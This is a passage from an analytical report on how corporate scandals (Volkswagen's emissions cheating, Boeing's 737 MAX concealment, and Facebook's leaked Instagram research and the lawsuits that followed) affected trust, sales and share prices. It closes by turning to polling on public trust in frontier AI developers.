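- **Customers.** Surveys found that brands were weaker after data breaches, and more customers left after the other events. The study of fraud that CFA Institute summarizes found that when the share of a firm's sales going to a particular customer fell by 1%, the firm's net income fell by a median of $1.23 million. Neither study establishes when customers came back.
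- **Employees.** Akey and colleagues found that firms raised pay by $600 to $1,200 a year per employee after data breaches, but only if the breach had exposed employees' own records. A firm with 5,000 employees would pay an extra $3 million to $6 million a year. This suggests that regaining employees' trust costs money, though it doesn't show that fewer people apply for jobs at a firm after a scandal.
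- **Lenders.** In the American accounting cases, reputation made up more of the loss at firms with more debt, as one would expect if lenders began to charge them more. Karpoff and colleagues also cite a 2009 study by Murphy, Shrieves and Tibbs in which other kinds of corporate misconduct led to lower earnings and a higher cost of capital.

The evidence strongly supports the claim that reputational penalties are small when the victims are outsiders, and gives it fair support for minor financial offenses. The claim is wrong for serious accounting fraud. There is less evidence that penalties are brief, because most studies covered only the first few days, and those that covered longer periods found effects that lasted for years.

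### What a recovered share price means

A firm's share price can recover while its customers still distrust it, even if those customers are free to leave. This is because the fall on the day of exposure already includes the losses investors expect in later years. Suppose they expect distrust to cost the battery firm $15 million a year for three years. Ignoring interest, the firm's value falls by $45 million at once, then rises by $15 million a year as fewer years of losses remain. After two years, it has regained two-thirds of what it lost, even if customers trust the firm no more than they did on the first day.

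Other news can also lift the price. The firm might settle its lawsuits for less than investors had feared, or the government might start to subsidize electric bicycles. If the whole market has risen by 20% since the scandal, a share that has only returned to its old price is still well behind the market. A share price may also stay low long after customers have forgiven the firm, for example because the firm borrowed heavily to pay for a recall.

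The share price is an even weaker measure of trust among people who don't trade with the firm. Residents of a polluted town may distrust a company for decades without costing its shareholders anything, so the small reputational penalties for pollution are not evidence that trust survived. Mays Business School recommends that researchers measure reputation more directly where they can. For the battery firm, they could ask customers whether they believe its safety claims, or see whether customers switch when a rival offers a compatible pack at the same price.

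## Volkswagen and Boeing after exposure

Volkswagen's share price and survey scores fell sharply after regulators exposed its emissions cheating in September 2015, but the scandal barely hurt its worldwide sales. *The Impact of Environmental Fraud on the Used Car Market* (Ater and Yoseph, 2022) found that its used cars lost value in Israel, and *Firms and Collective Reputation* (Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2023) estimates that American buyers also turned away from other German carmakers. Boeing's case is harder to interpret because the information it had withheld about the 737 MAX came out alongside two crashes that killed 346 people and a 20-month grounding.

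### How Volkswagen hid the software

In 2006 Volkswagen was designing a diesel engine for the United States, which was tightening its limits on nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful pollutants. The company's engineers realized they couldn't meet the limits and still build a car that enough people would buy. Volkswagen later admitted in a plea agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice that the engineers wrote software that recognized the standard laboratory test and ran the emissions controls fully only during the test. Some engineers objected, but a supervisor told them to continue and, in effect, not to get caught.

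Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of these vehicles in the United States, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. On the road, they emitted up to 40 times the legal limit. When parts began to fail in some cars in 2012, engineers suspected that the software was leaving them in test mode for too long. Two supervisors who heard this explanation told the engineers to destroy the document that illustrated it. Volkswagen later gave customers a software update that it described as an improvement. The update made the cars better at recognizing a test.

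In March 2014 a study by West Virginia University found very high emissions from two Volkswagens on the road. The next month, employees briefed a supervisor on the fines the company could face if regulators discovered the software. Staff then gave regulators false technical explanations for more than 18 months. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* calls this a strategy to "disclose as little as possible".

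That strategy failed when regulators threatened not to approve the 2016 models. On August 19, 2015, an employee ignored instructions and told California officials that some cars treated emissions differently during tests. Volkswagen formally admitted the cheating to regulators on September 3. The EPA made it public on September 18, and Volkswagen apologized two days later. This counts as third-party disclosure because customers learned of the cheating from a regulator, even though Volkswagen had already confessed privately. Meanwhile, about 40 employees had deleted thousands of documents.

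The apology was also incomplete. On November 2 the EPA accused Volkswagen of cheating with its larger 3.0-liter engines too. Volkswagen denied it the same day, but its subsidiary Audi conceded it on November 19. Anyone who had thought better of the company for its September admission now had good reason to reconsider.

### How far the shares fell

Reports of the first fall in Volkswagen's shares range from 18.6% to 38%, mostly because journalists measured it at different times. On Monday, September 21, the preferred shares were down 20.7% by late morning (Smith, 2015, *Billions wiped off Volkswagen shares by emissions cheating scandal*) and closed down 18.6%, at €132.20 (Business Standard, *Volkswagen's shares plunge 18.6 percent*). By Tuesday afternoon, IBTimes UK's *Volkswagen emissions scandal* reported a two-day fall of 38%, but the shares closed at €106, down 35% over the two days (Business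 Recorder, 2015, *Volkswagen stocks close down 19.82pc*).

The closing prices are consistent. A close of €132.20 after a fall of 18.6% implies that the shares had stood at about €162.40 on Friday, and €106 is 34.7% below that. Bachmann and colleagues give 33% because they use the dollar-priced shares traded in New York. *Here's a timeline of Volkswagen's tanking stock price* (Snyder and Jones, 2015) gives "about 30%", a figure that includes a third day, when the price had recovered slightly.

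The shares kept falling for another week and a half. According to Volkswagen's annual report, they reached their lowest close, €92.36, on October 2, about 43% below the price before the scandal. By the end of the year they had risen to €133.75, still 18% below the pre-scandal price. The New York shares were still down 24% at the end of August 2016. These comparisons start from September 18, so they exclude an earlier fall of more than a third since March, which was partly due to worries about China's economy.

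Investors seem to have stopped believing Volkswagen's figures by the time of its second disclosure. In early November the company said it had found irregularities in its fuel consumption data and expected them to cost €2 billion. Its market value fell by more than €5.5 billion, according to Fortune's *Volkswagen shares plummet after new emissions bombshell* (2015). Some of that fall may have been a delayed reaction to the EPA's accusation two days before. But investors had seen the company mislead regulators, so they had little reason to trust its estimate of a new problem. They were probably too pessimistic, since the shares rose again when Volkswagen cleared the matter up.

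How much of the shareholders' total loss came from damaged trust depends on what investors expected Volkswagen to pay. Ater and Yoseph report that shareholders had lost nearly $45 billion by October 2, when Volkswagen had set aside €6.5 billion (about $7 billion) for fines and recalls. If investors believed that figure, about $38 billion of the loss is left to explain. By the end of 2018, however, the company had set aside €29 billion (about $32 billion at the 2015 exchange rate). If investors foresaw all of those costs, only about $13 billion is left. Neither estimate accounts for movements in the wider market, so the reputational penalty could lie almost anywhere in that range or even outside it.

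### Sales, resale values and surveys

The Volkswagen brand did worse in the places where the scandal was most relevant to buyers, even though the Volkswagen Group's worldwide sales rose. The group delivered 10.3 million vehicles in 2016, 3.7% more than in 2015, and overtook Toyota as the world's largest carmaker. That total covers 12 brands and many countries, including China, where the group sold very few diesel cars.

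| Deliveries | Change from 2015 to 2016 |
|---|---|
| Whole group, worldwide | +3.7% |
| Whole group, Europe | +4.0% |
| Volkswagen brand, Western Europe | −2.0% |
| Volkswagen brand, Germany | −7.2% |
| Volkswagen brand, United States | −7.6% |
| Audi, United States | +4% |

The brand's American sales fell 7.6% that year while the overall market was almost flat, so it lost market share. Some of the fall reflects the diesel models that Volkswagen could no longer sell. But the company was also offering discounts of about $4,400 a car, according to The Drive's *American Car Sales Just Set Another Record in 2016*, and would presumably have sold fewer without them. Audi had cheated too, yet AudiWorld's *Audi breaks annual U.S. sales record with 210,213 deliveries* reports its best American year so far. Perhaps many buyers blamed the Volkswagen brand named in the headlines and didn't know or care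 that Volkswagen owned Audi.

Used cars offer a cleaner test because researchers can compare the affected models with similar ones. Ater and Yoseph used Israeli records of diesel cars built between 2009 and 2015 to compare Volkswagen's manipulated cars with other makers' diesels, a year before and a year after the news. Resale prices of the manipulated cars fell by 6% and the number sold fell by 18%. Almost all of the drop in sales was among private sellers, while leasing firms and other companies sold about as many as before.

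If buyers had only come to value the cars less, companies and private owners should both have lost sales. Ater and Yoseph suggest that buyers' distrust of the manufacturer also spread to private owners, who might be getting rid of a bad car. Companies could reassure buyers with a warranty, but private owners couldn't, and many who were happy with their cars kept them instead of accepting a low price.

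Surveys showed much larger changes. *How VW Lost the Public’s Trust* (2016), by Reputation Institute, a consultancy that sells advice on reputation, scored Volkswagen in six countries on a 100-point scale of trust, admiration, esteem and good feeling. Between early and late 2015, Volkswagen's score fell from 80.6 to 57.1 in Germany, from 82.7 to 52.8 in Britain and from 69.7 to 61.0 in the United States. In early 2015 about half of British and Italian respondents strongly agreed that they would give Volkswagen the benefit of the doubt in a crisis, but only one in five did by the end of the year.

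These scores were a poor guide to sales. Volkswagen's reputation fell almost three times as far in Germany as in the United States, but the brand's deliveries fell by about the same proportion in both. The drop in the American score also varied between surveys. In the Harris Poll, Volkswagen fell from 75.21 to 54.75, more than twice the drop that Reputation Institute measured (24/7 Wall St.'s *Volkswagen Tops List of Worst Company Reputations*, 2016).

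That put Volkswagen last among the 100 companies in the 2016 Harris ranking. A year later, according to O'Dwyer's *Amazon Tops Harris Poll's Rep Study* (2017), it had risen to 91st with only a slight gain in its score, helped by new scandals at Wells Fargo and the airbag maker Takata. Axios' *Brands bounce back after scandal* (2023) described its reputation as recovered, but the improvements it lists are in the company's products, vision and business trajectory, and it doesn't mention ethics or trust. Americans may have decided that Volkswagen makes good cars again without deciding that it is honest, which would fit the experiments in which trust in competence was easier to restore than trust in integrity.

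### Damage to other German carmakers

A scandal at one firm can damage others that people associate with it, an effect economists call spillover. Spillover is difficult to measure because the same scandal can also send customers to those firms. An American who gives up on Volkswagen may buy a BMW, while another who was about to buy a BMW may lose faith in German cars altogether.

Bachmann and colleagues first compared monthly US sales of BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Smart, which belonged to German firms outside the scandal, with sales of makes from other countries. They left out Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche. Sales of the two groups had grown at similar rates before September 2015. Afterwards, annual sales growth was 9.2 percentage points lower for the three German makes than for the others. The gap was still 8.4 points when they counted only cars that don't run on diesel, so a loss of interest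 in diesel can't explain much of it.

To separate spillover from switching, they then built a model of how Americans choose cars. It combined sales and prices with surveys in which buyers named both the car they had bought and the one they had most seriously considered instead. Those second choices show where buyers would go if a make became less attractive. The model also estimates how much buyers care about price, which makes it possible to express a loss of appeal in dollars:

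fall in value = fall in appeal ÷ sensitivity to price = 0.327 ÷ 1.590 × $10,000 ≈ $2,057

On average, Americans valued cars from the innocent German makers $2,057 less after the scandal, about two-thirds of the $3,057 drop for Volkswagen's cars.

The 34.6% fall in annual sales is a model estimate. Bachmann and colleagues calculated how many cars the three makes would have sold in America in 2014 if buyers had already valued them this much less and all prices had stayed the same.

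| Effect on BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Smart | Cars per year | Share of 2014 sales |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers value German cars less (spillover) | −244,607 | −34.6% |
| Buyers switch away from Volkswagen | +77,342 | +11.0% |
| Buyers' taste for diesel changes | +1,300 | +0.2% |
| Total | −165,965 | −23.5% |

These firms' recorded sales did not fall by a third, and The Drive lists Mercedes among the winners of 2016. The model compares sales with what they would have been without the scandal, but even on that basis 23.5% looks high next to a 9.2-point slowdown in growth. The $2,057 estimate is also imprecise. Given the published standard error, the true figure could plausibly be anything from a loss of about $4,200 to a gain of about $100.

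The estimated size of the effect depends heavily on the model. In an August 2019 version of the paper, Bachmann and colleagues estimated that spillover alone had reduced the three makes' sales by 472,084 cars, almost twice the later figure, but that the total loss was smaller, at 104,661. That version measured the effect on 2016 sales, while the published one uses the 2014 market and a revised model. In both versions, spillover hurt the other German makers more than switching helped them. I put much more weight on that finding than on the 34.6%.

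Bachmann and colleagues attribute the spillover to a shared reputation for "German engineering", a phrase the carmakers had used in their American advertising. Press mentions of it rose fivefold in September 2015. Other evidence counts against the alternative explanation that buyers suspected BMW and Mercedes of cheating too. The West Virginia researchers had also tested a BMW, which passed, and both firms used a different and more effective way of cleaning exhaust. Google searches for Volkswagen rose sharply, but searches for BMW and Mercedes didn't rise.

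Twitter posts showed a similar pattern. Hostile posts about Volkswagen jumped after the news. For the other German makes, hostile posts stayed at their usual level, while the share of favorable posts fell 3.5 percentage points from the previous month's average of 12.3%. People seem to have praised these makes less without accusing them of anything. This evidence is only suggestive, because someone can suspect BMW without searching for it or posting about it. If people suspected BMW only because it is German, that would itself be a kind of shared reputation.

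Self-interest gives a company less reason to be candid when some of the damage from a scandal falls on its competitors. Volkswagen's managers had no reason to count BMW's lost sales when they decided to hide the software. A firm in that position will conceal more than is good for its industry, even if it weighs its own risks correctly. The same would be true of AI companies if the public judged them as a group.

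### What Boeing withheld

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled. Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. Faulty readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and both planes crashed.

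The US House transportation committee's final report, published in September 2020, concluded that Boeing had withheld crucial information from regulators, airlines and pilots. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and found the result catastrophic. Pilots' manuals didn't explain MCAS. Boeing had also known since 2017 that an alert meant to warn pilots when the plane's two sensors disagreed didn't work on most of the fleet, and it kept this from airlines until after the first crash.

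In a January 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the officials who decide how much training pilots need. The two had learned in 2016 that MCAS could operate at much lower speeds than the officials believed, and didn't tell them. Boeing wanted to avoid mandatory simulator training, which would have made the plane more expensive for airlines to adopt. A jury later acquitted the only pilot prosecutors charged.

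Boeing also played down the danger. After the first crash, it told the public that the MAX was as safe as any airplane that had ever flown, although an internal review had already identified MCAS as a safety issue. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US stock markets, fined Boeing $200 million in 2022 for misleading investors.

### Crashes, grounding and concealment

The crashes, the grounding and the discovery of what Boeing had hidden all contributed to its losses, and their effects overlap. The order of events helps a little to separate them. Newspapers reported in November 2018, soon after the first crash, that Boeing hadn't told pilots about MCAS. This can't have troubled investors much, because the shares reached a record high on March 1, 2019. In the two trading days after the second crash, the shares fell by about 11%, as one country after another grounded the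 plane.

The best single test came on October 18, 2019, when the press published messages in which a Boeing technical pilot said he had unknowingly lied to regulators. Investors already knew about the crashes and the grounding. Boeing's shares fell by almost 7% that day, cutting its market value by roughly $14 billion. This isn't a pure measure of lost trust either, since angry regulators might keep the plane grounded for longer and the messages would help anyone suing the company.

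The grounding was expensive for Boeing regardless of whether people thought the company was honest. In January 2020 Boeing estimated the cost at more than $18 billion, mostly from compensating airlines and disrupted production. But concealment may have caused much of this indirectly. If regulators had understood MCAS, they might have insisted on a second sensor or better training, which might have prevented the crashes. A firm's largest loss from hiding a danger can come from leaving it unfixed, and no experiment on confession and exposure can measure that loss.

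Some airlines still wanted the 737 MAX even though Boeing had deceived them about a product on which their passengers' lives depended. Boeing lost more orders than it gained in 2019, but that June, with the plane still grounded, the owner of British Airways signed a letter of intent for 200. Ryanair ordered 75 more in December 2020, weeks after American regulators cleared the plane to fly. The pandemic disrupted air travel so badly that it is hard to judge the scandal's effect from later orders and share prices.

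In Boeing's own polling in December 2019, 40% of regular fliers said they were unwilling to fly on the 737 MAX, according to The New York Times.

On January 5, 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight, giving investors new reason to be wary. Nobody died. Investigators found that four bolts were missing when the plane left Boeing's factory. This was mainly a failure of workmanship, but Boeing's shares fell by 8% on the next trading day, slightly more than they had when the pilot's messages came out. Five years earlier, investors might have treated the missing bolts as an isolated mistake.

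The travel site Kayak said that use of its filter for avoiding the MAX rose 15-fold, though from an unknown and perhaps tiny base. Alaska Airlines told investors that some customers had booked elsewhere, but that its revenue in February and March still beat the forecasts it had made before the accident. A more precise test would compare fares and bookings on MAX flights with those on the same airline's other flights on the same route at the same time of day.

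The legal outcomes also differ. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies and paid $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties, on top of settlements worth almost $16 billion. Boeing's 2021 agreement cost it more than $2.5 billion, including $1.77 billion for airlines and a criminal fine of only $243.6 million. After the panel accident, prosecutors said Boeing had broken that agreement, and in July 2024 the company agreed to plead guilty. A judge rejected the plea deal that December, and in May 2025 prosecutors replaced it with a $1.1 billion agreement that let Boeing avoid a conviction. The judge dismissed the charge in November 2025 over the objections of victims' families.

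### Why distrust and behavior diverged

In both cases people condemned the company far more readily than they stopped buying from it. This is partly because most people who answer a survey aren't about to buy anything. A German who has lost all respect for Volkswagen but isn't shopping for a car lowers the company's survey score without affecting its sales.

Buyers also differed in what they could see. Volkswagen's deception didn't make the cars less pleasant or less safe to drive, and owners would never have noticed the extra pollution, most of which harmed other people. Boeing's passengers had more at stake, but many don't know which plane they have booked, and an airline can change it on the day. Airlines knew what they were buying. They didn't have to rely on Boeing's assurances, because they could examine the corrected software themselves and regulators had studied it for 20 months.

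The availability of alternatives probably mattered even more. An American could replace a Volkswagen with any of about 30 other makes, and Volkswagen lost sales in the US despite heavy discounts. An airline that wanted a similar plane had only Airbus to turn to, and would have had to wait years for delivery and retrain its pilots. Boeing's customers had been wronged more seriously than Volkswagen's but were much less able to leave. Karpoff and colleagues' explanation that only a firm's trading partners can impose reputational penalties therefore needs the further condition that those partners have alternatives.

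## Technology platforms after leaks of internal research

In September 2021 The Wall Street Journal began publishing articles based on internal Facebook documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, had copied. The most damaging were about teenagers' mental health and Instagram, which Facebook owns. Facebook, which renamed itself Meta that October, lost trust within weeks but kept most of its users and advertisers. Lawsuits about five years later cost it the most.

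### What the Instagram studies measured

The leaked studies were opinion surveys and interviews. In the most quoted one, from 2019, researchers asked people which of 12 problems they had experienced, and whether Instagram made each of those problems better, made it worse or had no effect. One slide had the headline "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls".

The table shows some of the girls' answers, which Facebook's head of research published after the leak. For body image and suicidal thoughts, the last column is what remains after subtracting the other two.

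| Problem | Instagram made it better | No effect | Instagram made it worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body image | 22% | 45.5% | 32.5% |
| Suicidal thoughts and self-harm | 38% | 49% | 13% |
| Loneliness | 51% | 36% | 13% |
| Anxiety | 40% | 48% | 12% |
| Sadness | 57% | 34% | 9% |

The one-in-three figure covers only girls who already had body image problems. According to Michigan Public (2021), it came from about 150 respondents. With so few, the margin of error from chance alone is about 7.5 percentage points either way.

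Even with a larger sample, the answers would not be evidence of cause and effect. A girl who is unhappy with her body may blame Instagram for a feeling she would have had anyway, or may not notice harm it does cause. In an article that the Association for Psychological Science republished, the psychologist Candice Odgers similarly objected to relying on teenagers' own opinions as the only sign of harm. She told Michigan Public that large peer-reviewed studies of young people's media use have mostly found no link with well-being.

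A much bigger Facebook survey, of 50,590 people in ten countries, has the same limitation. According to a summary by the campaign group Fairplay, 48% of teenage girls said they often or always compared their appearance with others' on Instagram. That is good evidence that such comparison is common, but it doesn't show how much harm the comparison does.

### What Facebook had said, and how it replied

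In March 2021 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, told Congress that research had found that connecting with people on social apps could benefit mental health. Two months later Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, told reporters that the app's effect on teenagers' well-being was probably "quite small". Both statements were defensible summaries of the outside research, but both left out the problem with body image that the company's own researchers had found. Facebook had also not shared its studies with the academics and lawmakers who asked for them. This looks more like paltering, which is misleading people with true statements, than lying.

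Facebook at first defended the studies. In *Using research to improve your experience*, Instagram's head of public policy wrote that "we stand by this research" (Newton, 2021). Twelve days later, Raychoudhury (2021) instead stressed the research's limits in *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram*. Some of it relied on only 40 teenagers, and none of it measured cause and effect. On September 29, Facebook published two sets of slides with its own annotations.

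Raychoudhury's best point was that on 11 of the 12 problems, more of the affected girls said Instagram had helped than said it had made things worse. Other points were weaker. Raychoudhury complained that the Journal had not made clear which girls the "one in three" referred to, but the passage quoted in the reply says that the slide summarized research about girls "who experience the issues". Facebook's own headline left this out. The objection that teenagers' opinions can't prove that Instagram harms them also applies to their reports that it helps.

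Facebook could have published the same slides, with the same annotations, in 2019. Most of the results were favorable, and the experiments on confession suggest that readers would have trusted the explanations more if Facebook had given them before the leak. Publication would also have drawn attention to a problem that few people knew Facebook had studied. After Haugen testified to Congress in October 2021, The Economist's *Facebook is nearing a reputational point of no return* observed that people no longer wanted to hear even the company's plausible answers.

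### Trust, use and revenue after the leak

A Harris Poll trust score for Facebook fell from 16% before the Journal's articles to 5.8% in the week of Haugen's testimony, according to Business Insider. It recovered to 11% by late October, then fell to 6.2% after the company changed its name. A score that moves this quickly probably reflects the latest headlines as well as lasting trust.

Longer-running polls suggest that opinion of Facebook began a slow decline well before Haugen's allegations. Piacenza (2021), in *The Steady Decline of the Facebook Brand in America*, reports that 18% of American adults had an unfavorable view of Facebook before March 2018 and 35% did in October 2021. Only about half had heard much about Haugen's allegations, while two-thirds had heard about an outage that took Facebook's apps offline the same week.

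The decline also partly reversed. Based on the October 2021 figures, about 55% of adults had a favorable view of Facebook at that time, and Morning Consult's *Facebook Favorability Slightly Improves Following Announcement That Trump's Ban Will End* (2023) puts the share at 61% in February 2023. Four points of that gain came in one month, mostly from Republicans, after Meta said it would let Donald Trump return, a decision unrelated to teenagers or to the company's candor.

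Any effect of the leak on Facebook's share price is hard to detect. The shares fell by about 5% on October 4, the day after Haugen's first television interview, but that was also the day of the outage. A much larger fall came on February 2, 2022, when the shares dropped 24% in after-hours trading, from $323.00 to $246.53 (Sharma, 2022). Investors had just learned that Facebook's daily users had fallen for the first time. *Meta shares tank amid Facebook global daily user decline* (Moyo, 2022) reports a tiny decline, from 1.930 billion to 1.929 billion, and the total was still 5% higher than a year earlier.

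In Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2021 Results* (2022), executives gave other reasons for the company's difficulties. They said TikTok was competing for people's time and users were moving to short videos, which carried fewer ads. Apple had also changed its iPhone software to limit tracking, which made ads harder to target and measure. Even so, advertising revenue was 20% higher than a year before.

Executives would rather blame Apple than their own conduct, so their account doesn't rule out some effect from the leak. The number of ads shown in North America fell by 6%, which might reflect the leak, since Americans had heard more about Haugen than most people. But Apple's changes and competition from TikTok could also explain the drop. The number of users worldwide barely changed, so a mass departure is unlikely, though there could have been small losses in one country.

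Meta still grew after the leak. It reported 2.11 billion daily Facebook users in December 2023 and revenue of $134.9 billion for that year, up from almost $118 billion in 2021. The Economist had also warned that Facebook could lose its young, liberal staff. The company added more than 3,700 employees in the quarter after the leak and ended it with 23% more staff than a year earlier, although these totals don't show who left or turned down a job.

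### The Cambridge Analytica comparison

In March 2018 journalists revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had obtained data from roughly 87 million Facebook profiles through a personality quiz. The scandal changed what users believed about Facebook's handling of their data. NBC News' *Trust in Facebook has dropped by 66 percent* describes repeated surveys of about 3,000 users by the Ponemon Institute, a privacy research firm. In 2017, 79% agreed that Facebook was committed to protecting their personal information. A week after the news, the share had fallen by about two-thirds, to roughly 27%.

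In November 2018, only 22% of Americans trusted Facebook with their personal information, compared with 49% for Amazon, according to a Harris Poll for Fortune. The scandal may also have hurt public opinion of other technology companies. The Week's *Facebook's popularity has plunged dramatically* reports smaller falls in opinion of Amazon, Google, Apple, Twitter and Microsoft, but these were measured over five months, so some of the decline may have come before the scandal.

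Larry Ponemon, who led the surveys, predicted that some users would leave. Piacenza found little change in the share of American adults who said they used Facebook daily, except among the youngest, for whom it fell from 44% in December 2017 to 38% in October 2021. They may have preferred other apps. Worldwide, Facebook's daily users grew from 1.40 billion at the end of 2017 to 1.93 billion at the end of 2021.

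Belief in Facebook's commitment to privacy collapsed, while general opinion of the company worsened more slowly and use hardly changed. Haugen's disclosures in 2021 may have done less damage because, after Cambridge Analytica, many people already expected little from Facebook.

### From internal documents to court

State attorneys general began investigating Instagram's effects on young people in November 2021 and sued Meta in 2023. They alleged that the company designed features to encourage compulsive use, illegally collected data from children under 13 and misled the public about safety. According to an unsealed version of the complaint, quoted in *The states suing meta over youth mental health reveal more* (2023), Meta received over 1.1 million reports of under-13 users on Instagram in about four years and disabled only a fraction of the accounts. Meta called the documents "cherry-picked".

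The trial began on August 18, 2026, and the two sides announced a settlement eight days later. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) gives the terms, which needed court approval. Meta would pay the states up to $17 billion over ten years, though some reports say $18 billion. It would limit users under 18 to two hours a day unless a parent agreed to more. It would also have to accept an independent auditor and stop making misleading statements about its safety features.

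The internal surveys probably mattered more as evidence of deception than as evidence of harm. A slide based on 150 answers can show what Meta's staff believed while executives were reassuring the public, but not that Instagram damaged anyone's health. Washington, D.C.'s attorney general, Brian Schwalb, went further than the leaked surveys can support when he said that Meta's research "confirmed the platforms were addictive and harmful", as quoted by News From The States. The case ended in a settlement, so no court decided the question.

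Lawsuits also brought out documents that Haugen's leak had not made famous. In a filing that became public in November 2025, school districts described a 2020 experiment in which people who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. The districts alleged that Meta ended the project and buried the result. Meta said it had stopped the project because the method was flawed. An experiment is better evidence of causation than a survey, but people who know they have given up Facebook may report feeling better because they expect to. *Meta Outlines Economics of Addiction Business Model* (2026), by the campaign group Tech Oversight Project, interprets another document as a plan to use teenagers to recruit the rest of their families.

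Young people, school districts and local governments have filed thousands of other lawsuits against social media companies. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million. The judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*, and Meta has appealed (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict*, 2026). It isn't clear which documents, if any, persuaded the jury. The sum is small for Meta, but if 3,000 similar plaintiffs each won as much, the awards would total $18 billion.

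That may be why the companies have since settled so many of the cases. Meta, YouTube, Snap and TikTok all settled with a Kentucky school district before its trial could start in June (Reuters' *Meta settles first US case over school costs* (2026)). A second Los Angeles trial, over the claims of two teenagers, ended when Snap, the last remaining defendant, settled on November 2 (Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026)).

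The largest penalty arose from the Cambridge Analytica scandal, eight years after it broke. In September 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Facebook had misled users about privacy. Hendricks (2026), in *'No corporation is too powerful'*, counts 43,899,720 violations, each with a maximum penalty of $5,000. That comes to about $219 billion, which the judge reduced to $25 billion. The Federal Trade Commission had fined Facebook $5 billion over privacy in 2019.

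Besides evidence of Meta's internal conduct, New Mexico's lawyers cited a 2010 newspaper article in which Zuckerberg told users they controlled how Facebook shared their information (Schuettler, 2026, *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*). State officials had argued that only damage to the share price would change the company, but Meta's shares traded 2% higher after the ruling. Investors had known about the verdict for weeks, and may have expected a larger penalty or a reduction on appeal.

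These sums are large relative to a quarter's profit but small relative to Meta's market value of about $1.8 trillion. Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026) reports that a $9.89 billion charge for the states' settlement cut quarterly operating profit to $12.99 billion. In the same quarter, advertising revenue rose about 25 percent to $63.06 billion, and 3.64 billion people used the company's apps daily.

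Legislation has moved more slowly than the lawsuits. After Haugen's testimony, Morning Consult found that 77% of the public wanted Congress to protect children better and 68% wanted companies to disclose their internal research. The Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but the House didn't vote on it before that Congress ended.

### Why people who distrust a platform stay on it

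Many people kept using Facebook while believing it was harmful. Leger's *Facebook, the Whistleblower Claims and the Outage* (2021) found that 59% of Americans thought Haugen's claims were true and 62% said Facebook harmed people's mental health, but 75% said it kept them in touch with loved ones. A teenager who quits Instagram on their own loses contact with classmates who stay, even if the whole class would be happy to quit together.

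Switching apps also did little to help users who wanted a company they could trust. In a Washington Post–Schar School poll from November 2021, 72% of respondents distrusted Facebook with their data, compared with 63% for TikTok and 60% for Instagram (The Hill's *Poll finds distrust of Facebook, TikTok and Instagram*). Users who left Facebook for Instagram were still using a Meta product. TikTok still took time away from Facebook and Instagram, so people will move to an app they enjoy more even if they don't trust it.

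Most users pay Meta nothing. Its revenue comes from advertisers, who hadn't been deceived by Instagram's research on teenagers. Firms lose most when the people they have wronged can stop doing business with them, but the teenagers and their angry parents mostly weren't Meta's paying customers. Advertisers also had little reason to fear for their own reputations. In Piacenza's October 2021 poll, respondents most often said that learning a company advertised on Facebook wouldn't change their opinion of it. Apple's changes, by contrast, made the ads less effective, which gave advertisers a direct reason to spend less.

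### Whether the leaks produced more openness

The annotated slides that Facebook released in 2021 helped outside researchers, but the company published them only after the Journal had reported their contents. A Meta official later told Canada's parliament that the company funds independent research on teenagers' well-being and that the results so far are "really mixed" (openparliament.ca). But funding a study doesn't necessarily give researchers access to the company's data, and Lifehacker Australia pointed out after the leak that Facebook still decided which questions to ask of that data and whether to release the answers.

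Other evidence suggests Meta became more guarded. In 2025, four current and former employees told Congress that, weeks after Haugen's leak, the company had tightened its rules for research on sensitive subjects, including children. They said it had suggested that researchers either describe their findings more vaguely or involve lawyers, so that legal privilege might keep the findings confidential. Meta denied suppressing research and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in its virtual-reality division since 2022. Neither account shows whether the company studies harm to teenagers more or less than before the leak.

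Leaks and lawsuits give companies a reason to study the harms of their products less. A company that never asks girls about body image has no findings to leak, and plaintiffs will find it harder to prove what its executives knew. Honest internal research becomes a legal risk if courts punish companies for what they knew but can't easily punish them for failing to ask.

Outside access reduces that problem because it doesn't depend on the company being willing to investigate itself. The European Union's Digital Services Act, which the European Commission proposed before Haugen's leak, requires the largest platforms to give approved researchers access to some of their data. The auditor in the American settlement would have broad access to Meta's information and could take concerns directly to the attorneys general.

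## Disclosure, leaks and public trust in frontier AI developers

Frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have much less public trust to lose than Facebook had before the Cambridge Analytica scandal. By late 2026 most Americans distrusted the people who run these companies, and several alarming stories about their models had come out, some through the companies and some through the press.

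### Trust in AI companies and worry about AI

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, asked American adults how much they trust the leaders of AI companies. In response, 3% said a lot, 21% some, 29% not so much and 45% none at all. A Pew Research Center survey in November asked about technology leaders in general and found that 33% of adults had confidence in them to act in the public's interests, a lower share than for the other groups it asked about (Ludwig, 2026, *Key finding*).

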